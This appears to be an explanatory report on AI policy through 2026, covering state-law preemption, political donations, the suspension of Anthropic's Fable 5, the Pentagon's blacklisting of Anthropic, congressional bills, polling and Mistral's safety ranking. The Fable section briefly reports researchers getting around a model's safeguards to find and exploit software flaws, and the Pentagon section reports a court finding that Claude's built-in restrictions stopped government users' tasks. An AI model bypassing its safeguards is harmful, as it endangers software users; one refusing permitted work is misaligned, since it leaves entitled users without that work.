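In the United States, the fight over speed has largely been about whether states may regulate AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order exempted child safety from the national rules it proposed, which suggests that rules against the harms people found most upsetting were the hardest to remove.

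Companies and investors also put money into elections, on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that favors light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's frontier AI law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards.

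The popularity of AI products helped create the fortunes behind these donations, but it also made voters care about the issue, which can make politicians less willing to side with donors. By December 2026, Congress had moved away from overriding state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would have set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

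### The order to suspend Fable 5

The administration that had promised to remove barriers soon imposed a drastic restriction on an AI developer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

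Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made it identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government has not published evidence that contradicts the company's account.

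The order lasted 18 days and changed Anthropic's precautions. The company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. It promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, assign staff to work with the testers, and monitor reports of new bypasses around the clock. The early access could matter more than the filter because it applies to future models.

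Anthropic resisted a voluntary withdrawal and made these changes after a legal order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that officials had asked the company to take Fable off the market voluntarily. He adds that open conflict with the government could have hurt Anthropic's plans to sell shares, so the company had a financial reason to cooperate even if it thought the order was a mistake.

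The role of fame is less clear. A technical report prompted the order, not an outcry from users. However, Anthropic had publicized how dangerous Mythos could be two months earlier, which probably made officials quicker to believe the worst about its successor. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) notes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic because of their earlier dispute. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Both companies were famous and had very capable models, so these cases cannot show whether fame or capability drew the government's attention.

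The government did not publish its order to Anthropic, which limited what other developers could learn from it. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied officials. A rival that wanted to avoid the same treatment would have known that the government might act, but not what to fix. OSHA's press releases, by contrast, worked partly because nearby employers could read what a factory had done wrong.

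### The Pentagon punishes a refusal

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a government punishing a developer for keeping limits on the use of its model. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use of Claude. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would otherwise declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use emergency powers to force it to adapt its model. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

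The Pentagon notified Anthropic of the designation on March 4. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported that the designation put a $200 million contract at risk and relied on an authority "normally reserved for foreign adversaries". Anthropic challenged it in two courts. A San Francisco judge temporarily blocked it in March, but a Washington appeals court refused to suspend it in April, according to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026).

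At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that if the government did not trust Claude, it could simply stop buying it. The government's lawyer said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). So the government saw Anthropic's willingness to set limits as a risk in itself.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped tasks for government users more than once. A dispute over an ongoing military operation had also left officials unsure whether the model would work when they needed it. The majority rejected the claim that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its views on regulation, and found that the Pentagon had acted because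 the company refused an essential contract term.

According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California had ruled differently in August on a parallel designation under another law, calling the designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full Washington court to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

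Fame won Anthropic allies in its dispute with the Pentagon but did not protect it. Outsiders filed 15 briefs supporting the company and one supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The publicity may have made the dispute harder to settle, since neither side could back down quietly. But the Pentagon cared about Claude mainly because it was useful. A defense official quoted by Axios said the Pentagon was still negotiating only because it needed the company right away. A little-known company with an equally good model and the same limits might have faced the same demand.

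Anthropic kept its limits anyway. The designation may have discouraged competitors from adopting similar ones, but this would be hard to detect because companies rarely announce a decision not to set limits.

### What Congress has done and what voters want

In September 2026, public alarm about AI prompted a burst of activity in Congress. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a "kill switch" bill and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but no vote was scheduled on any of these proposals (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI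 Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The White House instead responded with a voluntary four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the end of September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described the plan as a continuation of self-regulation. On December 3, the companies and the administration set the first deadlines, including the end of December for hiring outside auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the plan is not legally binding.

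By early December, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress, and none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would test models | Power over releases | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government could block a release and limit how fast capabilities grow | Two Democrats and one Republican |
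| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers would need approval before release | One Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | One Democrat |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, but most of its rules would take effect only 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

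Voters generally want more caution than Congress has required. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. This is more informative than asking whether people like regulation, because the question included a trade-off. Hashim and colleagues also cite a poll by their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

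But Pew found in February 2026 that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, an even worse result than the companies got. Many people therefore want the government to regulate AI but don't expect it to do so well. Even if most people want a slowdown, members of Congress can safely ignore that opinion if few voters consider it when choosing a candidate.

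### Peaks of attention or particular harms

| What happened | Official response | Delay | When companies changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT data breach, March 2023 | Italian order | 10 days | After the order |
| Report on Meta's chatbots and minors, August 2025 | Senate investigation | 1 day | Before, when reporters asked |
| Lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, from 2024 | California's companion-chatbot law | About a year | Mostly before the law took effect |
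| ChatGPT well over 45 million EU users, October 2025 | EU designation | About 10 months | Unknown |
| Bypass of Fable's safeguards, June 2026 | Export-control order | 3 days after release | After the order |
| General alarm about AI, September 2026 | Voluntary agreement and new bills | Weeks | First deadline is December 31 |

Governments acted fastest when they already had the legal power and could point to a specific failure. General attention mostly produced hearings, bills and promises, but it can also change a pending law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models only after ChatGPT became famous.

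Companies tended to act before the law required them to when the change cost little or when families were suing them, but waited for an order when the change meant withdrawing a product. Laws on severe hazards have mostly followed what leading companies were already doing. Anthropic, for example, published its first safety framework two years before California's SB 53 required large developers to have one.

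Writing a voluntary practice into law keeps a company from abandoning it entirely, but SB 53 lets each developer decide most of what its framework contains. A developer can make a major change as long as it publishes the new version and explains it. Anthropic was therefore able to drop its pause pledge in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect.

### The trouble with Mistral

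Strict laws at home evidently do not guarantee a good safety score. Mistral, the Paris company that makes the chatbot Le Chat, came last of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, although the EU has the world's strictest AI law. Mistral also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. Meta refused to sign it but scored higher.

One reason is that the AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, so OpenAI and Google face the same duties there as Mistral does. Another is that the Commission's power to fine the makers of general-purpose models was due to start in August 2026, two months after the index stopped collecting evidence. The index also rewards published policies, while the AI Act lets developers give much of their documentation to regulators in private. Mistral may also have had less to test for, because its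 models are less capable than the leading American ones.

Mistral's low profile outside Europe fits the idea that obscure companies take less care, but inside Europe its prominence brought political support for lighter rules. In November 2023, when the company was months old, France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France wanted to protect a promising national company from rules that might slow it down, and Mistral had lobbied for lighter ones. Italy joined the proposal eight months after its data protection authority acted against ChatGPT. The EU's final law kept binding duties for the largest models.
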